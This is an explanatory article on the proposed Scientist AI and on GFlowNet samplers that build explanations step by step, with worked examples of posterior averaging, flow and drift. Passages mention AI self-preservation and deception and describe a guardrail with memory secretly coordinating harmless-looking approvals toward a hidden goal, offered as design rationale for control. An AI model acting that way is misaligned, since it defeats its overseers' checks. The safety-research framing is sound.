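# Do generative flow networks that build explanations step by step steer themselves?

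## What is a Scientist AI, and why does it build explanations step by step?

Scientist AI is a proposed type of AI that explains what it observes and estimates how likely statements are to be true, without pursuing goals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio conceived it, and the non-profit research organisation LawZero is developing it. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio cited deception, hacking and self-preservation in leading AI models as reasons for founding the organisation.

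Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe the design of a Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that an agent must have intelligence, the means to act on the world, and goals to be dangerous. A Scientist AI would have the intelligence, but its only action would be to return a probability, and nothing in its training would favour one state of the world over another. Scientists could use it to generate hypotheses and plan experiments. Bengio and colleagues also want it to serve as a guardrail for other AIs. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm, and the action would go ahead only if that chance were low enough. The guardrail would be only as reliable as these probabilities, so the way the system computes them matters.

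### Theories, and an average over theories

The 2025 design has two parts, a *world model* and an *inference machine*. The world model takes in observations and generates theories that could explain them. Each theory is a set of statements about the world and the causal links between them. The inference machine takes a question X, including any context, and a candidate answer Y, and returns the probability of Y given X. In principle, it does this by averaging the theories' predictions about Y, with more weight on the more credible theories. In practice, a neural network learns to approximate this average, partly from synthetic cases that the world model generates. The inference machine answers each query with no memory of earlier answers.

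Much of what goes into a theory is unobserved. Statisticians call an unobserved quantity that helps explain the data a *latent variable*. Overnight rain is a latent variable for someone who slept through it. The truth of a written claim is another, because a collection of text shows that someone wrote the claim but not whether it is true. The 2025 design treats the claim's truth as one possible hidden cause of its appearing in the text, alongside others such as the writer's intentions. A *latent explanation* is a set or chain of statements whose truth is unobserved, proposed to explain the data or support an answer.

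The wet grass example comes from Bengio and colleagues, but the numbers used here to show the arithmetic are invented. Someone gets up and finds the lawn wet. There are three possible explanations, and for simplicity exactly one of them is true. The *prior* is the probability of an explanation before anyone looks at the lawn. The *likelihood* is the probability that the lawn would be wet if the explanation were true. Multiplying the two gives each explanation a score, and dividing each score by the total gives the *posterior*, the probability of the explanation given that the lawn is wet.

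| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of wet grass | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rained | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 71% |
| The sprinkler ran | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 21% |
| Neither (dew) | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 8% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.38 | 100% |

Suppose the question is whether the road outside is also wet. Say the probability is 95% if it rained, 20% if the sprinkler ran and 30% if there was only dew. Weighting these by the posterior gives 74%. Someone who settled on rain as the best explanation would answer 95%.

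Bengio and colleagues base much of their safety case on the difference between those two answers. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one implies that an action will do harm, a guardrail should report a substantial chance of harm. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because a network that assigns all its probability to one explanation fits the data just as well as a network that keeps both. Deleu (2025), in *Generative Flow Networks*, a doctoral thesis from Bengio's group, likewise argues that several causal models can explain the observations equally well but imply entirely different causal conclusions, so choosing one arbitrarily could lead to unsafe decisions.

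For rain, the prior can come from weather records. There are no records of how often theories of the world turn out true, so the 2025 proposal bases their prior on length. A theory's prior halves with each extra bit needed to write it in some fixed language, so ten more bits divide it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Some penalty of this kind is hard to avoid. The number of possible texts doubles with each added bit, but the probabilities must still sum to one, so a prior that covers texts of every length must give individual texts less probability, on average, as they get longer. A long theory can still end up more probable than a shorter one, but if it is ten bits longer, it has to make the data 1,024 times more probable just to match the shorter theory.

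Bengio and colleagues count on this to keep out theories with a hidden agenda, since instructions for pursuing a goal would take up bits without helping to explain the data. They leave open which language to measure length in, which is a gap because a theory that is short in one language may be long in another.

### Too many explanations to list

A person can calculate a posterior over three explanations by hand in a minute. Suppose instead that an explanation is a chain of ten statements, each drawn from a thousand candidates. There are 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, such chains. A computer that scored a billion per second would need about 32 trillion years to score them all, more than two thousand times the age of the universe. Ignoring order and forbidding repeats reduces the number to about 2.6 × 10²³, which would still take the same computer about eight million years. A system meant to cover all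 of science would need far more than a thousand candidate statements.

What makes the posterior intractable is the total at the bottom of the table. Anyone can score two chains and find that one is three times as good as the other. Without the total over all chains, though, nobody can tell whether the better one has a posterior of 70% or of 0.007%. (At full scale even the score of a single theory needs an approximation, as Bengio and colleagues note, because a theory leaves so much unstated about the situation in which the data arose.)

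One way around this is to sample explanations from the posterior and average their predictions. With a thousand independent draws, the average estimates a probability near one half with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, however many explanations there are. But if the sampling method draws some explanations more often than their posterior probability warrants and others less often, the estimate will be biased, and a larger sample will reduce the standard error without correcting the bias.

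The classical method of drawing is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk among finished explanations. It moves from one explanation to a neighbour by comparing their scores, so it never needs the total. But it can stay around one group of good explanations for a very long time when every route to another group leads through bad ones. Bengio and colleagues therefore prefer to train a neural network that produces each explanation from scratch, an approach called *amortised inference*. Training takes a lot of computation, but it happens once, and every later draw takes little. For distributions over graphs, the survey *From topology learning to graph generation* (2026) reports that this approach often explores much faster than the random walk.

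A Scientist AI builds explanations step by step because no network can hold a separate probability for each of 10³⁰ possible chains of statements. A network can easily give probabilities for a thousand possible first statements, then for a thousand possible second statements given the first, and so on. Producing one chain of ten statements this way takes 10,000 probabilities. Building in steps also suits explanations that vary in length, since stopping can be one of the options at each step.

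The 2025 proposal uses the *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, which builds an object one piece at a time. It picks each piece at random, with probabilities that depend on what it has built so far. Training adjusts those probabilities until the network produces each finished object with probability proportional to its *reward*, a given non-negative score.

A GFlowNet is meant to produce objects in proportion to their reward, not to find the one with the highest reward. The word "reward" can mislead here because it comes from reinforcement learning, which trains systems to collect as much reward as they can. In their tutorial, Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) compare the GFlowNet's task to building with Lego: the aim is to be able to produce all the structures that look like boats, whereas a maximiser would keep producing the most boat-like one. The reward also doesn't have to come from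 outside the system. For explanations, it is prior times likelihood, which the system calculates itself. An explanation with twice the score of another should then appear twice as often, which is what drawing from the posterior means.

### What the 2025 proposal claims, and what it concedes

Bengio and colleagues claim that if the training loss of a GFlowNet falls to exactly zero, its samples follow the posterior exactly, and that only one such solution exists, apart from contradictory or impossible queries. More computing power should therefore bring the system closer to the right probabilities. The supply of data also limits a GFlowNet less than it limits a network that imitates human text, because a GFlowNet can go on proposing explanations, scoring them and correcting itself for as long as it has computing power. Bengio and colleagues would also use one GFlowNet objective when answering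 a question, to find short explanations that reduce the uncertainty about it, and another to propose informative experiments.

They acknowledge that no real network reaches a loss of zero, and that a sampler that has never come across a good theory may give it far too little probability. They also acknowledge that researchers had tried these methods only on domain-specific theories short enough for a neural network much smaller than the leading models to generate, and that nobody had yet shown how to scale up the methods.

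Since then, *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025) has applied a GFlowNet objective to chains of reasoning in a model that handles images and text. The plan for a Scientist AI has also changed. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) keeps the idea of sampling latent statements but divides the work between an Explainer, which proposes them, and a Predictor, which estimates how probable they are.

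### The causal-graph sampler of 2022

As evidence that GFlowNets can sample theories at all, the 2025 proposal cites two papers on causal graphs. The earlier one, *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022), which Bengio co-wrote, gives a complete working example of a machine that assembles an explanation piece by piece. On small problems, the result can be checked against the truth.

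The objects are networks of variables. An arrow from A to B means that B depends directly on A (under further assumptions, that A is a cause of B), and the arrows may not form a loop. The task is to sample these networks from their posterior distribution given a table of measurements.

Construction starts from a graph with no arrows. At every step, the neural network gives a probability for stopping and, if it does not stop, a probability for each arrow it could add. A filter removes arrows that are already there and arrows that would close a loop, so every graph along the way is a valid final answer with its own reward. That reward is the graph's prior probability times the probability it gives to the data, averaged over the possible strengths of its arrows. The arrows can be added in any order, so a graph with ten arrows can be built in 10!, or 3,628,800, different ways. The logarithm of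 the reward is a sum of one term per variable, and a new arrow changes only the term for the variable it points to, which keeps the computation needed for training low.

With five variables there are 29,281 possible graphs, few enough to list. Deleu and colleagues listed them to compute the exact posterior for each of 20 randomly generated networks, with 100 data points per network. They then compared the exact probabilities of features such as a given arrow, or a path between two given variables, with the sampler's estimates. The two sets of probabilities correlated strongly. This is the paper's best evidence that the method works as the theory predicts, but it comes from the smallest problem.

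Exact checks are not feasible with more variables. On simulated data with 20 variables, the sampler was competitive with random-walk and other methods. It remained competitive with 50 variables, but its results varied more, which the paper attributes partly to a network that had not learned to satisfy the training conditions closely.

They also tested the methods on real data, 853 measurements of 11 proteins in immune cells, with a published graph of 17 arrows for reference. They scored each method on how well its arrow probabilities separated the arrows in the reference graph from the absent ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The GFlowNet scored 0.541, and six other methods scored between 0.479 and 0.548. No method did much better than chance, and the reference graph may itself be incomplete. The variety of graphs each method sampled is more informative. BCD Nets,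 a competing method, produced only two distinct graphs in a thousand draws, while the GFlowNet produced many, much as the random walks did.

A second protein dataset, with 5,400 measurements and some interventions on the cells, allows a more telling comparison because an earlier study had computed the exact posterior probability of each arrow. Those probabilities scored 0.816. The GFlowNet scored 0.700, better than the 0.665 of the older random-walk sampler but well short of the exact posterior, on a problem with 11 variables.

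Two of the limitations that Deleu and colleagues report matter for building a Scientist AI. Training became harder as the dataset grew, because plentiful data concentrates the posterior on a few graphs, and a single arrow can then change the score enormously. A Scientist AI would have to learn from a very large amount of data. The method also assumes that every variable has been measured and infers only the arrows between them, whereas a Scientist AI would have to propose causes that are not in the data.

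*Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey, Subramanian and colleagues, 2023), the follow-up that the 2025 proposal cites, extends the sampler so that it also picks the strengths of the arrows once the graph is complete. Test problems in this line of work have stayed small. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026) uses graphs of 5, 10 and 15 variables, though even 15 variables allow about 2.38 × 10³⁵ graphs. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) uses simulated graphs of 10 variables and, again, the protein data.

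### Building on its own choices

Suppose the sampler first draws an arrow from A to B. From then on, the filter excludes the arrow from B to A and any other arrow that would complete a route from B back to A. Sampling only adds arrows, so the first one stays in the finished graph, and the network chooses each later arrow using a graph that contains it as input. Bengio and colleagues describe the same loop for GFlowNets in general, where each new state becomes the input to the next step.

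An explanation made of statements would grow in the same way, within a single query. After "it rained overnight", a statement about full gutters is a much more natural next piece than one about the sprinkler. The part already built is the *prefix*, and the dependence of a system's later outputs on its own earlier ones is *self-conditioning*. Self-conditioning is fine in itself, since the parts of a good explanation have to fit together. The problem would be *drift*, which is self-conditioning that moves the finished explanations, or the answer drawn from them, away from the posterior. If the network chooses a poor first piece more often than the evidence warrants, does anything in its training correct for that, or does the rest of the explanation follow from the mistake?

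## What did the single-query rule exclude, and what does it allow within one query?

The 2025 plan for a Scientist AI blocks one way a system's outputs could influence its later ones. Bengio and colleagues require each answer to depend only on the current query. Every query goes to a "fresh instance", so identical queries give identical results. If the network keeps a running state while reading a long input, that state resets when the next query begins.

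The single-query rule is meant to keep an agent from forming. An agent usually has a lasting internal state that holds its goals and its picture of itself and its situation, which it updates as observations come in. Bengio and colleagues worry that such a state would make the system aware of its own situation and could come to hold goals that nobody intended. For example, a guardrail with a memory could approve a series of actions that each look harmless but together serve some goal. Without a memory, it would have to coordinate with past approvals it has no record of. In the 2026 redesign, Bengio and colleagues keep the Predictor stateless as a further defence against such strategies.

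The rule only works if earlier answers stay out of later queries. A user who pastes yesterday's answer into today's question restores some of the memory the rule removes. According to the 2025 plan, someone would turn the system into an agent by feeding it its own outputs along with new observations. The plan also considers a hidden agent that works out its situation from clues in the question. To guard against this, Bengio and colleagues would avoid mentioning the AI in the question or, where they can't, stipulate in the question that the AI has no contact with the world.

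A system that draws explanations at random will draw different ones each time, so its answers will vary a little. To give identical results as promised, it must reuse the same random numbers. This makes an answer repeatable but no more accurate, so an unlucky set of draws would give everyone who asks that question the same misleading answer.

### Memory within a query

The rule does not limit what the system does between receiving a query and answering it, and the plan calls for it to do a good deal. Bengio and colleagues regard a network's immediate answer as a quick intuition that can be incoherent or biased, so the system may first generate explanations, much as recent language models write out a chain of thought.

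While the system builds an explanation, the prefix serves as its memory. The prefix disappears when the query ends, so it can't carry a goal into the next query. If the system draws several explanations independently, each starts from an empty prefix, so a poor choice in one doesn't affect the others. That choice can still spoil its own explanation, and if the same poor choice is likely in every draw, it will spoil the average too.

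### When dependence is harmless

Suppose a necklace has vanished from a safe. The detective has two suspects, the butler and the niece, and two possible methods, using the spare key and forcing the safe. Given the evidence, there is a 60% chance that the butler is the thief. If he is, there is a 90% chance that he used the key. If the niece is the thief, the chance that she used the key is only 20%, because she probably didn't know where it hung. An explanation consists of a thief followed by a method.

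The method depends heavily on the thief, and that is as it should be. The chain rule of probability gives

P(thief, method) = P(thief) × P(method | thief),

and for longer explanations

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

This holds for every joint distribution. A sampler that draws each piece with the right conditional probability therefore produces each explanation with exactly its posterior probability, however strongly the later pieces depend on the earlier ones. It produces the butler with the key 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the time.

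The order makes no difference either. The detective could start with the method, choosing the key 62% of the time, and then name the butler in 87% of those cases, which again gives 54%. But drawing the thief and the method independently would be a mistake, because the niece would then use the key in 25% of the explanations, when the evidence supports only 8%.

### When dependence becomes drift

The same case can go wrong in several ways. The table gives the correct probabilities and the results of two sampler faults.

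| Explanation | Correct | Butler named too often | Niece's method drawn wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, with the key | 54% | 81% | 54% |
| Butler, by force | 6% | 9% | 6% |
| Niece, with the key | 8% | 2% | 36% |
| Niece, by force | 32% | 8% | 4% |
| Thief used the key (total) | 62% | 83% | 90% |

Suppose the sampler draws an early piece with the wrong probability, naming the butler 90% of the time instead of 60%, and does everything after that correctly. The chance that the thief used the key then comes out at 83%. No later step can correct this, because an explanation that starts with the butler also ends with the butler. No single explanation looks suspicious either, since the method always fits the thief. Bengio and colleagues want explanations to be internally coherent, which they would measure by the joint probability of the statements. That probability depends on the first piece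 as well as the fit between the pieces, so it contains the information needed for a correction, but the correction still has to reach the first choice during training.

*The sampler continues badly from an unfamiliar prefix.* Now it names the thieves in the right proportions, but its training included few cases with a guilty niece. After naming her, it continues as it would for the butler and chooses the key 90% of the time, so the overall estimate for the key rises to 90%. A model trained only to continue other people's explanations is especially prone to this fault, because its own choices can lead to prefixes that no training example contained.

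*Someone treats one sampled explanation as if its first piece were evidence.* The sampler makes no error here. The detective draws a single explanation, which names the butler, and reports a 90% chance that the thief used the key, as though the butler were known to be guilty. If the draw had named the niece, the report would have been 20%. Over many such cases the reports average the correct 62%, so checking only the average would miss that every individual report is far off. Averaging over enough draws within each query solves this. The 2026 redesign averages over a small set of sampled statements. With four independent draws in the detective's case, all four would name the butler 13% of the time, and the report would still be 90%.

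### A model's own choices as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analysed what happens when a model wrongly treats its own choice as evidence. Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from recordings that leave out what the expert knew. Given that the expert opened box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is.

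Then the model has to choose a box, and it picks one at random because it has no information about where the prize is. If it treats this choice the way it treated the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picked, although the correct probability is one half.

The remedy is to treat the model's own choice as an *intervention*, something the model brought about itself, and to learn only from its results. For a hidden fact θ (where the prize is), a choice a and a result o, the two calculations are:

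- own choice as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- own choice as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The second line omits the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have made this choice if θ were true. This factor has no meaning when someone who didn't know θ made the choice.

Another of their examples has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and loses. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third. But a model that counts its own play as evidence also multiplies those odds by six, because the expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best. Playing and losing therefore doubles the odds. In one run of 20 plays,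 such a model chose machine 3 nineteen times although it won only five times. In a second run it settled on another wrong machine, and in a third it found the best one. When the model treated its plays as interventions, it ended up on the best machine in all three runs. Three runs are weak evidence on their own, but the doubling explains how a model can get stuck on a wrong machine.

Better models and more data don't remove this delusion, because the recordings lack what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues contrast it with the errors a model makes in unfamiliar situations, which shrink as the model learns to predict the expert better.

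A sampler that draws explanations from the posterior doesn't make this mistake while it builds one. After naming the butler, it uses the conditional probability of the key *if* the butler did it. The 60% chance of naming him already accounts for the possibility that he is innocent. The mistake begins when someone treats the draw as new evidence about the real thief. The draw came from the existing evidence and some random numbers, so it adds no information about the thief.

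Ortega and colleagues' analysis applies if the system gathers new facts partway through an explanation. If it searches the butler's room because it sampled the butler, what it finds there is evidence, but its decision to search there is not.

It also applies to a language model trained to imitate human text, when people take its explanations as accounts of the world. People who write "the butler did it" usually have grounds, so human text containing that sentence will probably go on to mention fingerprints or a witness. A model that writes the sentence more or less at random will tend to add the fingerprints too. The resulting text may be a perfectly good sample of what people write, but its evidence about this theft is made up.

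Ortega and colleagues expect little or no trouble in two cases. The two calculations agree if nothing hidden influenced the recorded choices, and they differ only slightly if the observations reveal almost all of the hidden facts. The second case would be little help to a Scientist AI, because it needs to average over explanations when the evidence leaves several of them open. The 2026 redesign treats the predictions that the system releases as interventions.

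### Errors that breed errors

The most direct measurements of self-conditioning come from language models, which learn differently from GFlowNets. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

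Some of this is simply errors accumulating. A model that gets each step right with probability 99% has only even odds of completing 69 steps without a mistake. But Sinha and colleagues also found that accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. They scored each turn on whether the model had correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake did not by itself count against a later turn.

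The decline could have come from the growing length of the input or from the models' own earlier errors. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as they put more errors into the history. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect after a correct history but got worse after a faulty one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation will continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

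Qwen3's "thinking" models, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason before they answer, did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Showing ordinary models only the most recent turns also helped. Both results support the single-query rule as a way to improve accuracy, separate from its role in preventing agency, because a system that doesn't see its old answers can't copy their faults. This remedy is of little use within an explanation, where later pieces have to fit earlier ones.

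Telling the models to recheck their work was less effective. Gemma3 models improved at first, but rechecking used up their context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and often made mistakes in the recheck. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) offers a possible reason why instructions may not be enough. It examines small models that repeat a command after being shown that it failed, and tests whether they misunderstand the error or just copy text from the input. If copying is the cause, a clearer error message won't help, and the remedy is to remove the failed command from the input or block the model from producing it again.

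The running total is an artificial task. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures on three benchmarks for AI agents, and estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. They made these judgements by hand, without a controlled comparison.

### Recovering from a bad start

Other experiments study the reasoning within a single answer, which is closer to building an explanation. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, sampled 64 chains of thought for each of 60 competition mathematics problems. They counted everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, and asked the model for an answer based on that step alone. When this early answer was wrong, final accuracy was 40% lower on average. The correlation between early and final accuracy was 0.60.

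Differences in problem difficulty could produce a correlation, although the gap also appeared within groups of similar difficulty. Liao and colleagues therefore ran an experiment. They took a correct write-up of a solution, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, and used the rest as the first step of a new chain. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached the right answer 94.8% of the time. When they changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10, its accuracy fell to 28.5%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

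Part of that drop may come from copying a number. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested chains in which the reasoning and the stated answer disagreed. A model with 3 billion parameters was right 95% of the time when the reasoning was faulty but the answer line was correct, and 40% of the time when the reasoning was sound but the answer line was wrong. Whether early or late errors did more damage also depended on how the chain was laid out. Liao and colleagues had removed the explicit answer, but an altered number elsewhere in the text could have a similar effect.

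Recent reasoning models recover well from many disturbances. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open models on problems that all of them could solve, including 600 in mathematics. They cut each model's own chain at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and altered it in one of seven ways, such as adding a wrong step or a made-up mathematical fact. The same model then continued from the altered chain eight times. In most settings, most of the eight answers were still correct for nearly all problems. Early interference did more harm than late, and the smallest model recovered least. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, also found that small models lost 50–60% of their accuracy when arithmetic errors were injected, while larger models lost much less.

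Recovery seems to depend on expressions of doubt, such as "wait". They normally appear in about 15% of sentences, become more frequent straight after most kinds of interference, and return to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing the chain kept its content but removed much of the hedging, and the models continued in the more confident style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of sentences. Paraphrasing also produced the most consistent loss of accuracy. So the tone of a prefix can steer what follows, even when everything in the prefix is true.

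Recovery depends more on which model continues the chain than on which model started it. When QwQ-32B took over a disturbed chain from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it recovered on 97.1% of problems. When the small model took over from QwQ-32B, it recovered on 67.1%, only slightly more than the 65.3% with its own chains.

These results look much better than those of Liao and colleagues, and much of the difference comes from the choice of cases. Von Recum and colleagues mostly inserted one foreign step into a sound chain, on problems within the models' abilities. Liao and colleagues also built a test of 53 harder problems, each with a flawed first step from which two models had failed to recover. Most of the eight models they tested were between 3.7% and 11.4% less accurate than when they started from the question alone. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost no accuracy. An explanation sampler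 would more often encounter this second kind of case, where the poor first piece is its own, sounds plausible and contradicts nothing around it.

*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) trained a model to continue from the openings of failed solutions, and it became better at recovering from misleading early reasoning. This kind of training helps directly with unfamiliar prefixes, but it does not ensure that the model chooses its own openings in the right proportions.

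### How early a chain settles

An opening can strongly influence the reasoning that follows even if it makes no claim. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), starting with "Okay" tended to lead to long reasoning with checks and reversals, while starting with "To" led to a short, direct solution. Forcing the long style improved performance by up to 60% on unusual arithmetic, such as adding 6 and 3 in base 7, but the short style did better on simple factual questions.

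*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found real uncertainty about the answer early in the reasoning of several models, but after some point, further steps seemed to have no causal influence on the answer. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) traced when wrong answers became fixed in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. In 33.8% of the errors, the wrong option was already in the lead by the midpoint of the reasoning and stayed there.

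The detective's sampler settles on a thief at its first step even when it works perfectly, so settling early is not in itself drift. In tests with one right answer, researchers can count how often a model gets back to that answer, but they can't see whether the model would sample several good answers in the right proportions.

*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) comes closer to that question. It cuts a model's reasoning at various points, lets the model continue many times from each, and records how often the continuations reach the same solution as the original. For the three models tested, this share typically reached 90% between 40% and 80% of the way through the reasoning. It jumped when the model first tried a concrete assignment, by 11 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, 18 for OLMo and 44 for Qwen3-1.7B. In 18 of 23 OLMo responses, the model first tried the same assignment that a fixed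 search procedure would have tried first. A habit of searching in a certain order may therefore determine which of several valid solutions the model gives.

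## How does a generative flow network choose the first piece of an explanation?

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) chooses the first piece of an explanation in proportion to the total reward of the finished explanations that piece can lead to, with an adjustment for explanations it could build in more than one order. It has to estimate these totals because it has not built the explanations yet. If it chooses a first piece too often, it can't correct for that at a later step.

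### The graph of partial explanations

A *state* is any explanation the system could build, whether empty, partial or finished. An *edge* s → s′ means that adding one piece to s gives s′, which makes s a *parent* of s′ and s′ a *child* of s. Construction begins at the *initial state* s₀, the empty explanation, and ends at a *terminal state* x, a finished explanation with a reward R(x). A complete route from s₀ to a terminal state is a *trajectory*. Every step adds a piece, so a trajectory can't return to an earlier state, and the states and edges form a *directed acyclic graph*.

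This graph is easy to confuse with the causal graphs that the 2022 sampler draws, each of which is a single state. An edge leads from one causal graph to the same graph with one more arrow. The sampler may stop at any state, so each state also has a "stop" edge to a terminal copy of itself.

The graph of states is far too large to store, so the neural network takes in only the current state and outputs numbers for the edges that leave it.

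### Flow

A team led by Emmanuel Bengio introduced the GFlowNet in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021). The paper treats the graph of states as a network of channels. Water enters at the empty explanation, divides at each state and leaves at the finished explanations, and the amount that leaves at each one equals its reward. The *edge flow* F(s → s′) is the amount that runs along an edge, and the *state flow* F(s) is the amount that passes through a state. No water appears or disappears, so the flow into a state equals the flow out of it. The flow at the start, F(s₀), is therefore the sum of all the rewards. This sum, usually written Z, is the same total that makes the posterior over a large set of explanations so hard to calculate.

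Suppose a house has lost its power. Each explanation gives the location of the fault and then its cause. The example has four possible finished explanations, with invented rewards.

| First piece | Second piece | Reward | Probability of drawing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the fault is in the house | A fuse blew | 1 | 2/8 × 1/2 = 1/8 |
| A: the fault is in the house | The wiring failed | 1 | 2/8 × 1/2 = 1/8 |
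| B: the fault is in the street | A storm brought down a line | 5 | 6/8 × 5/6 = 5/8 |
| B: the fault is in the street | Workers cut a cable | 1 | 6/8 × 1/6 = 1/8 |

The rewards fix the flows at the ends, and adding backwards from there gives the other flows. A leads to rewards of 1 and 1, so its flow is 2. B leads to rewards of 5 and 1, so its flow is 6. The flow at the start is the sum of these two flows, 8.

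The sampler then moves forwards, choosing each edge in proportion to its flow. This rule is the *forward policy*:

P_F(s′ | s) = F(s → s′) / F(s)

At the start, the network gives A a probability of 2/8 = 0.25 and B 6/8 = 0.75. After B, it gives the storm a probability of 5/6. The storm explanation therefore appears with probability 0.75 × 5/6 = 5/8, which equals its reward divided by the total reward, as intended. The other three explanations each appear with probability 1/8.

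The result depends on adding up the rewards of all the endings an opening can lead to. If the sampler chose A and B equally often because each has two endings, it would draw the storm explanation only 42% of the time instead of 62.5%. If it compared only the best ending of each opening, 5 against 1, it would draw the storm explanation 69% of the time. An opening can also get a large flow from many middling explanations. A third opening with ten endings of reward 1 would have a flow of 10, so the sampler would choose it more often than B, even though the best single explanation begins with B. This matches the posterior, because the true explanation is more likely to be among those ten than among B's two.

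In the original 2021 paper, Bengio and colleagues prove that the rule works in every such graph. The proof goes step by step from the start. The sampler always visits s₀, so the probability of visiting it is F(s₀)/Z = 1. Now suppose that the sampler visits each parent s of some state s′ with probability F(s)/Z. The probability of visiting s′ is then the sum over its parents of

F(s)/Z × F(s → s′)/F(s) = F(s → s′)/Z

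The flows from the parents add up to F(s′), so the sampler visits s′ with probability F(s′)/Z. For a finished explanation, this is R(x)/Z.

In the power-cut example, the 75% for B is also the posterior probability that the fault is in the street. The forward policy gives exactly the conditional probabilities used in the chain rule.

### Several routes to one explanation

In the power-cut example, only one route leads to each finished explanation. An explanation that is a set of statements usually has several routes, because the sampler can add the statements in different orders.

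Suppose the sampler can use three statements about the power cut. "There was a storm" and "a dead tree leaned over the line" explain the outage only together, while "workers cut a cable" explains it on its own. The only finished explanations are {storm, tree} and {cable}. Each has a reward of 2, so the sampler should produce each one half the time.

The sampler can reach {storm, tree} by adding either statement first. If each first statement got the full reward of the explanation it leads to, the storm, the tree and the cable would each get 2. The sampler would then choose each of them a third of the time, and {storm, tree} would appear in two thirds of the draws because its reward was counted twice.

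This error grows quickly with the length of the explanation. The 2021 paper also proves that a sampler that ignores the overlap draws x in proportion to n(x)R(x) instead of R(x), where n(x) is the number of routes to x. If statements can be added in any order, a set of two has 2 routes and a set of ten, like a causal graph with ten arrows, has 3,628,800. With equal rewards, the sampler would draw the longer set about 1.8 million times as often as the shorter one, which would cancel roughly 21 bits of the 2025 plan's length penalty.

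To avoid the double counting, a GFlowNet divides the flow of each state among that state's parents. The *backward policy* gives the shares:

P_B(s | s′) = F(s → s′) / F(s′)

The backward policy is the probability that a trajectory passing through s′ came from s. If it divides the flow of {storm, tree} equally between its two parents, the storm and the tree each get a flow of 1, and the cable keeps its flow of 2. The sampler begins with the storm 25% of the time, the tree 25% and the cable 50%. Now {storm, tree} appears in half the draws.

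The shared flow can also be divided unequally. If the storm gets 90% of it and the tree 10%, the sampler begins with the storm 45% of the time and with the tree 5%, but {storm, tree} still appears in half the draws. A strong preference for one opening is therefore not always a sign of drift, because when both openings lead to the same explanation, the preference affects only the order of the statements.

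*GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) shows that the designer can choose the backward policy freely. The policy can treat all parents equally or favour short routes, or the network can learn whichever division makes training easiest. The paper also shows that for every possible flow, exactly one flow has the same amount on every edge and bases each choice only on the current state, so the network can ignore the order in which the pieces arrived.

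Once the rewards and the backward policy are fixed, only one flow fits them. *Trajectory balance* (Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) derives this result and shows experimentally that the choice of backward policy affects training. In its experiments, samplers moved across a 64 by 64 grid by going right or up. They learned much faster when they could adjust the backward policy than when it gave all parents equal probability. They also tended to take all their steps in one direction before turning, perhaps because a neural network can represent that pattern more precisely than a mixture that varies from cell to cell. *Universality and Convergence of Generative Flows* (2026) has since given a theoretical account of how a fixed backward policy affects how training converges.

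Text written from left to right has no such overlap. The only parent of a piece of text is the same text without its last token, so P_B is always 1. Two wordings of the same explanation still count as separate objects, and the backward policy does not change that.

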